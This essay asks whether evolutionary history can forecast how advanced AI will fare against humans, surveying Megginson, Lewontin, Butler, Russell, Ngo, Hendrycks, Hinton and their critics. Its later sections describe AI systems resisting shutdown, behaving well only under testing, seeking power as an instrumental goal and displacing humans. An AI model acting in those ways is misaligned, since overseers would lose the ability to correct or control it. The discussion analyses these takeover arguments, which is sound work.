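# Can evolutionary history predict how advanced AI will fare against humans?

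## What the comparison between species and AI claims

People often argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing advanced AI systems to a new species and using the history of life to predict what will happen when they appear. Some argue that the more intelligent species prevails, as humans did over gorillas and perhaps over Neanderthals, so AI may prevail over humans. Others reply that adaptable species are the ones that survive, or that evolution supports no forecast about AI at all.

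The claim that the species most responsive to change survives, rather than the strongest or the most intelligent, is usually attributed to Charles Darwin, but he never wrote it.

### A saying and its origin

The wording goes back to Leon Megginson, a management professor at Louisiana State University, who spoke to the Southwestern Social Science Association in April 1963 about what American business could learn from Europe. According to Darwin's *Origin of Species*, Megginson said, "it is not the most intellectual of the species that survives", nor the strongest, but the one best able to adjust to a changing environment. He then applied the idea to civilisations. He was paraphrasing Darwin and used no quotation marks.

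In The Panda's Thumb's *Survival of the Pithiest* (2009), Nick Matzke, then a biology graduate student, traced the sentence to Megginson. Quote Investigator's *Charles Darwin?* (2014) covers more of its later history. In 1964 Megginson repeated the passage in a petroleum trade journal with the words "so says Charles Darwin". A 1968 book on oil and Arab development used a shortened version as an epigraph and named Darwin as its author. The sentence appeared in a textbook on international management in 1982, and in a bankers' magazine in 1985 without the clause about intellect. A witness before a US congressional committee credited a variant to the lawyer Clarence Darrow. The sentence is also in the stone floor of the California Academy of Sciences, though Darwin's name is no longer there, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *The evolution of a misquotation*.

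The claim could still be true despite the false attribution, but it has no special authority. Megginson was interpreting a book for people in business, and he had no count of surviving and extinct species to support the claim. His paraphrase also blurs two meanings of "adapt". A firm or a civilisation adapts by changing what it does, whereas a population adapts, in Darwin's sense, because some of its members leave more descendants than others, even if no individual changes. Whether species last longer when their members readily change their behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

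### Fitness, selection and extinction

Darwin did not coin "survival of the fittest" either. The philosopher Herbert Spencer did, after reading the *Origin*, as the Darwin Correspondence Project notes in *Fake Darwin*. In biology, "fitness" has a technical meaning different from strength or health. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), quotes a textbook definition: the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the average for its population.

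Natural selection changes a population through differences in fitness. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's account to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in reproductive success). While these conditions hold, the population evolves. Lewontin's 1970 wording required that fitness itself pass from parent to offspring, which Godfrey-Smith considers too strict. For example, if tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height gives that generation no advantage. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring inherit the varying trait.

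The conditions are very general. They say nothing about genes, and they apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its differences. They also leave room for advantages that a simple count of offspring would miss. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which every organism splits into two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every parent leaves exactly two offspring, yet A spreads. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves the equation

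1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring produced at that age. For A the equation becomes 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For B it becomes 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each type, ten days produce 1,024 of type A and 32 of type B.

Type B has lost nearly all its share of the population, but its numbers are still 32 times what they were at the start. Lewontin makes the same point with two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds in more broth than either can use. Natural selection occurs there even though neither strain takes anything from the other. So selection alone does not imply that the loser disappears. That requires another condition, such as a shortage of food that both types need.

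Whether one organism is fitter than another also depends on their environment. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage.

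The saying about survival concerns whole species, which biologists treat as lineages. A lineage is a line of descent, such as a species or a group of related species, that can persist, split or go extinct. It goes extinct when its last member dies without leaving descendants, and its persistence is how long it lasts before then. Selection among the members of a species can make the species less likely to persist. Lewontin's example is a group of house mouse genes that get into more than their fair share of successful sperm. They spread for that reason, even though mice with two copies die or are sterile. In a small population, every mouse can end up with two copies of a sterility gene, and the population then dies out.

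Lewontin's conditions can in principle hold for species as well as for individuals, since some species split more often or last longer than others. In 1970 he found almost no direct evidence of selection among species, and noted that biologists widely accepted the idea anyway.

### What counts as winning

Calling a species successful applies a standard of value, as Daniel McShea (2023) points out in *Evolutionary Success*, and there are several such standards. A lineage can be abundant, it can persist, or it can dominate, meaning that what happens to other species depends on it. Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others. Popular writing about humans shifts between them. The *Introduction* to the book that contains McShea's essay, by Hugh Desmond and Grant Ramsey (2023), cites descriptions of humanity as an "evolutionary success story" and as the planet's dominant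 species.

Ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of the squid, show that an abundant species may not last long. Some species left enormous numbers of fossils over wide areas but died out within a million years or so, which makes them useful to geologists for dating rock. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile of New Zealand, belongs to a lineage that split from that of lizards and snakes roughly 250 million years ago and still exists, though it has almost no power over other species. After people brought rats to New Zealand, wild tuatara survived only on offshore islands.

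Humans do well on dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich put humans and their livestock at more than 96% of the total mass of mammals and attribute this position to intelligence, above all the collective intelligence of human groups. But the figure includes cattle and pigs, which are abundant because humans breed them for food, so it also shows that abundance and power are only loosely connected. The human record on persistence is short. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and nobody yet knows how long it will last.

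The two slogans at the start of the debate therefore need not contradict each other, though both could be false. "The more intelligent species wins" is most plausible as a claim about dominance, while "the most adaptable species survives" is a claim about persistence.

### From Butler's letter to the present debate

Comparisons between machines and species are almost as old as Darwin's theory. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, begins with the American botanist Asa Gray, who in July 1860 explained Darwin's theory by comparing evolution to the improvement of boats. Owners alter old boats, keep the best designs for each purpose and stop using the rest. Three years later Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, used the comparison to make a prediction.

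Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a pseudonymous letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, predicts that machines will succeed humans "in the supremacy of the earth". People improve machines daily and keep adding to their power of self-regulation, which Butler thought would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He expected humans to be domesticated, becoming to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. They would be well treated, and probably better off, because machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler thus predicted that humanity would lose its dominance but survive and even improve.

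The letter also raises points that later writers disagree about. Butler says that usefulness to humans has done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, which means that humans do the selecting. He thinks machines will depend on people only until machines have reproductive organs of their own, which he expects people to work towards because it benefits them. He closes by calling for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude to machines has already begun.

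*Babbage Meets Darwin* describes several variations on this idea that soon followed. In 1865 Butler himself described machines as additions to the human body, which implies that they are not rivals, but by the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) he feared that they would live on people as parasites. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that builds slightly varying copies of itself, of which those best at obtaining fuel run longest. Such machines roughly meet the conditions that Lewontin set out a century later, and Marshall thought that selection might give them sympathy and a moral character. The narrator of a George Eliot book from 1879 expected instead that humans would die out and leave a planet of unconscious machines.

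Boudry and Friederich think many of the early predictions depended on the idea that evolution steadily produces greater complexity and intelligence, with machines as the next step. Lewontin's conditions do not imply such a trend. The present debate has mostly moved on to two other arguments. The capability argument is that a much more intelligent lineage comes to control or displace a less intelligent one, and that advanced AI may do so to humans. Its best-known version is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with gorillas. The selection argument, which Dan Hendrycks set out in 2023, is that competition among AI systems is itself natural selection and will favour selfish systems that push humans aside. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun are among those who reject any such inference. They argued in 2019 that AI systems have no reason to want dominance, because natural selection did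 not produce them. Boudry and Friederich take a position in between. They compare AI under human direction to a domesticated animal, but see grave danger if it ever escapes that direction and reproduces by itself.

### What an analogy needs in order to forecast

All these arguments are analogies between a known case and a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form. The known case resembles the new case in certain respects and has some further feature, and the conclusion is that the new case has that feature too. Here the known case is an encounter between species, the new case is the encounter between humans and advanced AI, and the further feature is that one side lost control or died out.

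An argument by analogy needs resemblances that bear on its conclusion, so counting them is not enough. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but that is no reason to think line segments of the same length do. Some resemblances weaken the argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars is frozen now, but cold is an obstacle to life in both places, so the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is a better candidate for life.

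The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia describes, instead requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the outcome. He also requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. An older account by Mary Hesse is stricter and requires the connection to be causal. Hesse gives the comparison of heat with a flowing fluid as an example of an analogy that failed. It was fruitful for a long time but became unacceptable, in her view, once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

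The extinction of a species that lived alongside a more intelligent one supports a forecast about AI only if the difference in intelligence helped cause the extinction. If an imported disease or a change in climate caused it instead, the case doesn't support the forecast, however large the difference was. If intelligence did contribute, the forecaster must still explain how, for instance by helping the surviving species take the other's food, and show that something similar could happen between AI systems and people.

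A comparison can support a prediction even when the cause is unknown. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning, because they attracted the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and lightning resembled that fluid in twelve other respects. He knew of no mechanism and relied on the strong correlation, and he proposed an experiment to test the prediction. The equivalent for species is to collect many past cases, which forecasters call a reference class, and see how often the outcome occurred. This method needs enough cases and a reason to think that the new case belongs among them.

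Analogies also differ in how much they are meant to show. Some show only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets are inhabited, since they orbit the sun as Earth does. A forecast also requires an estimate of how likely the outcome is. Much of the disagreement over evolution and AI arises because a writer cites a past case of one species displacing another as grounds for concern, and a critic responds as if the writer had given a probability.

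### The questions to keep apart

The claim that a trait such as intelligence or adaptability makes a lineage last longer needs different evidence from the claim that one lineage's advantage eliminates another. Biologists can test the first by comparing many lineages, living and extinct, whether or not they competed. Testing the second requires cases in which two lineages met and needed the same things, and evidence of what caused the loser's decline. Either claim can be true without the other, since a trait might protect a species from drought and cold but be useless against a competitor, and a species might drive out its rivals and then not last long itself.

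Whether either result carries over to AI depends on how people build, copy, run and switch off AI systems. Someone can accept all the biology, including that humans displaced other species through intelligence, and still deny that AI will displace humans. Other arguments use the way natural selection shaped human desires as a model for what goals training gives an AI system, but that is a separate question from whether humans or AI will prevail.

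## The case that a more capable lineage displaces a less capable one

Several writers use both the capability argument and the selection argument, but each has its own premises and can fail separately.

### The gorilla problem

An adult gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet gorillas' survival depends on human decisions about logging, hunting and reserves. Russell named the "gorilla problem" after this situation in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A Cato Institute review of the book uses the term to introduce his central worry, which is how people could keep power over machines more intelligent than themselves.

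Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He thinks Alan Turing reasoned the same way in 1951, when Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

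The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In Bostrom's view, the fate of humans would depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way, though humans have an advantage that gorillas lacked because they get to make the first move. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, calls his fear in its simplest form "evolutionary", because it is that a smarter competitor will outmatch humanity.

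Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gives a more detailed version, which he calls the "second species" argument. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle a wide range of tasks as people do. The argument has four steps:

1. People will build AI systems that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals.
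3. Unless people find a way to prevent it, those goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such agents would gain control of humanity's future through their superior intelligence, technology and coordination.

Ngo expects AI systems to develop large-scale goals because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and a goal learned in training may later widen in scope. He expects these goals to conflict with what humans want because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. He thinks whether the systems would then take control depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict them in use, and how well humans cooperate.

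He is most confident that people will build such systems and least confident that they will be agents with large-scale goals. He gives no probabilities, but if each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance.

The history of species is evidence mainly for the last step, that superior intelligence leads to control. Ngo points out that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as through intelligence, so a forecast about AI also needs an account of the AI's motives. He concedes that his own account may rely too much on thinking of AI systems as people.

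Ngo thinks the argument can deserve attention without being certain. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space says that aliens will land within the next century. People might doubt the message, or doubt that the aliens are hostile, but they should still prepare. Ngo does not extend this reasoning to a catastrophe with a probability far below 1%, because he would take so low a figure as a sign that the concepts behind the argument are confused. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the argument more briefly, saying that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments about AI risk, quotes him calling this version "very far from airtight logic".

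### Why small differences between animals may prove little

Chimpanzees are cleverer than the monkeys in the same forests but have not displaced them, and cases like this appear to count against the capability argument. Its defenders, however, expect the difference between advanced AI and people to be far larger than the one between chimpanzees and monkeys. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, described superintelligence as better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. He thought even "Einstein, but for everything" understated the gap.

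*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives one reason to expect a large gap in capability between AI and humans. Microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that thought as well as a person, but at that speed, would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a negotiation. Unlike a human, it could also copy itself.

If intelligence brings control only when the difference is very large, comparing animals of similar intelligence can't reveal the effect. A chimpanzee may outwit a monkey, but it can't clear a forest for farmland or leave written plans for its grandchildren to complete. Humans can do both, and their effect on other species is correspondingly greater.

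This reply assumes that it makes sense to speak of a large difference in general intelligence. Russell thinks a single scale is useless for AI, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He doesn't expect AI to overtake humans at any particular moment. He argues that by the time AI systems are competent at all kinds of task, they will already be far ahead of humans in many of them, which is enough for the argument.

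AI Impacts also lists the objection that humans dominate other species through culture, by communicating and storing what they learn, rather than through individual brainpower. If so, a machine smarter than any single person might still be no match for humanity. But Ngo and Hendrycks both include collective ability in their arguments. Hendrycks estimates that a human brain can maintain 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI system could maintain thousands or millions with other AI systems.

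Defenders believe that only very large differences in capability matter, so they give most weight to roughly the last 100,000 years, when *Homo sapiens* spread from Africa to the rest of the world. Animals had competed for hundreds of millions of years before then, in far more contests, but none of them faced anything like a human society, which could accumulate technology over generations.

In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, kpurens argues from the fossil record that animals in the Americas had survived many climatic changes like the one at the end of the last ice age without major losses, then suffered a wave of extinctions when humans arrived. Extinctions also followed the arrival of people in Australia, Eurasia and the Polynesian islands. They were concentrated among large mammals, which would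 have competed with humans directly or indirectly. kpurens infers that intelligent agents can outcompete other species and eliminate them quickly, and that direct competition raises the risk.

How far humans caused these extinctions has to be judged from the evidence in each case. Even if humans caused nearly all of them, their value for forecasting is limited because the newcomer was the same species on every continent and island. We therefore cannot separate the effect of its intelligence from the effects of its other characteristics, such as its appetite for large animals.

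The post also gives two encouraging examples: Africa lost few of its large animals, which kpurens attributes to their evolving alongside humans, and dogs have prospered through partnership with people. The African example is less encouraging if AI develops quickly, because the animals there had a very long time to adapt to human hunters. A commenter on the post adds that humans are the only survivors of perhaps a dozen upright, highly social species from the past several million years, and expects humans to die out like the others if advanced AI becomes "ecologically competitive" with them.

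### Losing control and dying out

Gorillas are still alive, so the comparison with them, if sound, shows only that humans would lose control of their future. Ngo's conclusion is also about control. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further premise, for example that AI systems would want land, energy or materials that people need to live, and would not care enough about people to leave them any.

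Russell's account of how people might lose control of AI makes serious harm plausible. He imagines a highly competent machine pursuing a fixed objective that people specified badly. The machine could do harm without being conscious or hostile, because anything its makers forgot to include in the objective has no value to it. How much harm it would do depends on the objective and on how far human survival gets in its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Supporting that claim requires premises about both how much power the machine would have and what it would do with that power.

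The comparison with apes can even support an optimistic forecast. *Are We Their Chimps?*, an online post, predicts that a sufficiently capable AI system would identify with humans because they would be its precursors and share memories with it. The post compares this to how people identify, to some extent, with chimpanzees. But human sympathy for chimpanzees hasn't prevented them from becoming endangered.

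Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of today's AI, bases the capability argument on past cases. Hendrycks quotes him as saying that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton has since put more emphasis on one exception. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that smart AI systems would quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he added (Fortune, 2025).

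He repeated the idea in an interview with Hejuan Zhao (2025) in December, saying that evolution had done a great deal to shape maternal instincts and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. He made the case again on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to a TechCentral.ie column that criticises the metaphor for treating care and self-sacrifice as feminine.

These restatements all use the capability argument. Hinton's subgoals help a system achieve whatever else it is trying to do, so he does not need natural selection to explain them. His exception also makes it clearer that the argument depends on motives. A baby gets its way because its mother cares about it, although she could overpower it. Evolution produced that care because a baby carries its mother's genes. AI systems carry no human genes, so people would have to create equivalent care deliberately.

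### How Hendrycks applies natural selection to AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection will work against the deliberate design of AI systems. He expects selection to become a dominant force in AI development and to produce selfish behaviour. If both happen, the most influential AI systems will be selfish, even if nobody intends them to be.

He first argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different needs. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and modify existing systems, train new ones on the same data, or imitate a competitor's success. The variants will spread at different rates, because people adopt some systems widely and abandon others. He uses web browsers as an example of selection outside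 biology. Chrome gained users as Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft's replacement, Edge, now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

For the mathematics, Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, published by George Price in 1970, which contains no reference to genes. In its usual form it is

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)] / w̄,

where z is how much of a trait an individual has, w is the number of descendants or copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between the individual and its copies. Cov(w, z) measures selection, the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more copies. E(w Δz) measures changes that arise in the copying.

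Suppose that half of all AI systems are hard to switch off, and that businesses replace each of these with three copies and every other system with one copy. The share that is hard to switch off rises from 50% to 75%. If engineers removed the trait from two of every three copies that had it, the share would fall to 25%. Hendrycks's forecast therefore holds only if selection for harmful traits is stronger than people's efforts to correct them.

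Hendrycks thinks competition both strengthens selection and weakens correction. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), a shorter version of his argument written for *Time*, describes a chief executive who asks an AI assistant to draft emails. The assistant does this well, so the executive lets it manage the inbox and then make purchases from the company's bank accounts. After months without an error, supervision lapses. Firms that keep tighter control fall behind, so the executive hands over broader tasks, such as designing a product, until their own role is largely nominal.

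Competition also affects which systems firms choose. An AI system instructed not to break the law has fewer options than one instructed not to get caught, so the second will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and detection is unlikely. A system that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. A system that is costly to switch off because it is deeply involved in a firm's operations will outlast one that the firm can easily remove. Some people propose simply turning off a dangerous AI, but Hendrycks answers that "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off".

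Hendrycks calls a system's behaviour "selfish" if it helps to spread the system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system has any intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again. A gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies than the gene for killing them. Hendrycks also counts it as selfish in this sense when an AI system takes over a task and leaves a person jobless.

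Critics question whether this is natural selection when people choose which systems to copy. Hendrycks expects people to have less and less say in that choice as AI systems take over decisions and begin to design their successors. He also expects the process to be fast, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and software could go through many in a day, whereas a human generation takes decades.

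Selfishness of this kind does not make an organism powerful. Hendrycks describes a parasitic fluke that drives ants up blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them and become its next hosts, but flukes do not threaten human control of the planet. He uses the capability argument to explain why selfish AI would, citing the tigers and gorillas whose survival depends on people. He compares the AI systems he fears to an invasive species and predicts that humans would become a "displaced, second-class species". This outcome is again short of extinction, which he also considers possible.

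Hendrycks's argument, unlike Ngo's, implies that a developer could succeed in building an altruistic system and still see less scrupulous systems outcompete it. If the danger came from one system with the wrong goals, giving that system the right goals would remove it.

### Why kinship and reciprocity would not protect humans

Natural selection has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for this behaviour and argues that most of them would lead AI systems to cooperate with one another rather than with people.

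Reciprocity explains why animals help others when they can expect help in return, either directly or because helping earns them a good reputation. It works as long as each side has something to offer. Hendrycks observes, for example, that people cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens. Similarly, AI systems about as capable as humans might cooperate with them, but far more capable systems would gain little from doing so.

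Kin selection explains sacrifices for relatives. A gene for helping can spread when

r b > c,

where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the benefit to the one that receives help, and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the condition the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping a sibling must bring it more than twice what it costs the helper. Between a person and an AI system r is effectively zero, so no benefit to the person would be large enough. Copies of the same AI system, by contrast, would be more closely related than siblings. Hendrycks adds that humans are much closer kin to cows than to AI systems, and would not want to be treated as they treat cows.

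Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but cooperation would protect people only if a group of AI systems did better with humans in it. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop but vicious towards other troops.

Hendrycks has a different reply to the hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. For that hope to hold, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans, and AI systems must act on them. He doubts that anyone should rely on all three. For instance, an AI system that tried to maximise the total pleasure in the world might conclude that machines could use space and energy more efficiently than people do.

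### What Hendrycks proposes

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. He recommends combining several imperfect protections, as people did with masks, distancing and vaccines during the pandemic.

Some of the safeguards Hendrycks proposes apply to individual systems. Developers can design training objectives more carefully, for example by having a system simulate a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories and bargain over what it should do. But a system may behave well in tests and differently afterwards, like the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during inspections. Hendrycks therefore also proposes an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks immoral actions before the system takes them, and tools that inspect a system's internal workings for signs of deception.

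Hendrycks also proposes that many AI systems, with human help, band together against any that try to seize power. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. It would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if its members turned on humans. He also calls for regulation before accidents happen, and advises against giving AI systems rights for several decades, since rights would limit people's influence over which systems spread. Above all, he wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure itself, because selection would be much weaker without it.

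### Competition between states run by AI

Humans could lose out through selection even if no AI system competed with them directly. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article from November 2023, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country devotes itself to satisfying its human population. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it becomes more powerful, may conquer the first, and might eventually do without its humans.

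The competitors in this selection argument are states. The AI systems don't need any desire to dominate, because the article predicts that people working with them will supply it. Growing faster would not be enough for one country to eliminate the other, just as the slower-dividing organisms in Godfrey-Smith's example kept increasing while their share shrank. The argument works only if one country conquers the other or there is a shortage of something both require. The cost of supporting people must also be large enough to affect which country wins, and the article doesn't estimate that cost.

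The article advises humans to keep an economic role, so that a state gains nothing by neglecting them. It also offers a reason for hope from the history of life. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms persisted when animals and plants evolved, some living much as before and others moving into the guts of animals. Humans might likewise keep a place, because they need oxygen and organic food and machines do not. Machines might even be persuaded to mine the outer planets and leave Earth to people.

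## The case that evolutionary history supports no such forecast

In May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Four researchers replied that year with *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, in the magazine Noema: Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal. They accept that a superintelligent AI could conceivably wipe out humanity but think it extremely unlikely. One reason they give is that people who predict it from the history of species have misunderstood that history.

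### Extinctions that intelligence did not decide

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" cause the extinction of less intelligent ones. They agree that humans have done so, but they know of no other species that has. They also point to the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

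If plants did have that effect, a lineage can cause extinctions without any intelligence. This is consistent with Russell and Ngo's claim that a great advantage in intelligence is enough to give one lineage control over another, since the claim doesn't imply that intelligence is necessary. A counterexample would be a lineage that lost despite a very large advantage in intelligence. Devonian animals come closest, but none of them could work out what was happening to the air and water, let alone stop it.

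The plants had no aims and no hostility towards animals, yet they may have helped destroy most species. An AI system's lack of hostility would therefore not guarantee safety, as Russell argues on other grounds.

The absence of nonhuman cases is equally hard to interpret, because it fits two explanations. Intelligence may seldom matter in extinctions, and humans may be unusual for some other reason. Or intelligence may be decisive only when the gap is very large, as defenders of the capability argument think, in which case we would also expect only human cases.

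### Webs, ladders and mutualism

Richards and colleagues also object to ranking species on a "Great Chain of Being", with humans near the top. They argue that species depend on one another in a web with no top or bottom, and that biologists who write about dominance among animals usually mean relationships within one species. They suspect that people imagine evolution as a struggle between species because of patriarchal assumptions and humanity's own history as primates. In their view, natural selection is very likely to produce cooperation between species, including mutualism, in which both sides benefit.

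A web can still contain very unequal relationships, such as the one between people and gorillas. Russell's comparison requires only this inequality, not a ranking of every species on Earth. A belief can also be true even if primates are prone to hold it. Natural selection has produced parasites and predators as well as mutualists, so the overall frequency of mutualism is weak evidence about any one pair of species.

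When one species does cause another's extinction, according to Richards and colleagues, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the climate or habitat. They argued that none of these applied to AI in 2023:

- AI did not compete with people for resources, because people supplied its energy, raw materials, chips and networks.
- It could not physically hunt anyone.
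- Its carbon emissions were minuscule beside those of computing as a whole, and people would decide how many more data centres to build.

These routes to extinction do not exclude intelligence as a cause, since it may have made people better at all three.

Richards and colleagues conclude that mutualism between AI and humans is far more likely than competition. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people as much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen, and would try to preserve humanity. But if the history of life is too complicated to support a forecast of conflict, it seems too complicated to support a forecast of mutualism as well. A stronger reason for their optimism comes from industry rather than biology, since AI systems could not run without people.

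Richards and colleagues also describe two situations that would weaken this argument. If mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and cable-laying all ran without people, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were a drain on resources. If it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, it could kill large numbers of people. They expect many "checkpoints" on the way to either situation, at which people would notice the danger and could intervene.

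### Competence without understanding

Some critics go further and consider intelligence irrelevant in evolution. On their view, the fate of a lineage depends on its competence at surviving and reproducing, and most organisms have that competence without understanding anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". A virus takes over a cell's copying machinery without knowing the genetic code, and birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics. Humans also rely on such competence when they digest food without knowing any biochemistry.

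AI systems have the opposite combination of abilities. They can do mathematics and hold a conversation, which impresses people because people do these things consciously, but they can't feed, repair or reproduce themselves. A chatbot would stop within seconds if its servers lost power. These critics doubt that anyone could design a machine that sustains itself, because organisms acquired that ability through billions of years of trial and error. They expect an AI system left to fend for itself to go extinct.

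Reasoning ability doesn't keep a lineage alive by itself, but understanding can make up for what a body lacks. Humans have too little hair for an Arctic winter, so they make clothes. Engineers built aircraft in far less time than birds took to evolve wings. An AI system might not need anything like a metabolism if it could control the power stations and factories that people have already built. Whether it could is a question about technology, and the history of bacteria and birds provides little evidence about that.

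### Where the drive to dominate comes from

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that an intelligent machine would not want to take over the world. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. In their view, intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.

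Zador and LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because of their ancestry. Humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and leave more offspring. A species descended from elephants or orangutans might instead associate intelligence with cooperation. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over females.

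Unless male elephants are much cleverer than females, they are good evidence for the limited claim that something other than intelligence explains why males fight. Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that natural selection gave animals survival instincts, whereas AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Hendrycks rejects that premise because he expects natural selection to act on AI systems too.

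Dominance within a group also differs from power over another species. People have hunted rhinoceroses close to extinction for their horns, which some buyers believed to be medicine. The hunters did not need to outrank the animals to do this. An AI system without any drive to dominate could likewise harm people if pursuing its goals required something that people needed.

An AI system might also seek power as a means to another end, as in Hinton's argument about subgoals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses Bostrom's term for such aims, instrumental goals. A system can't finish its task once it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct.

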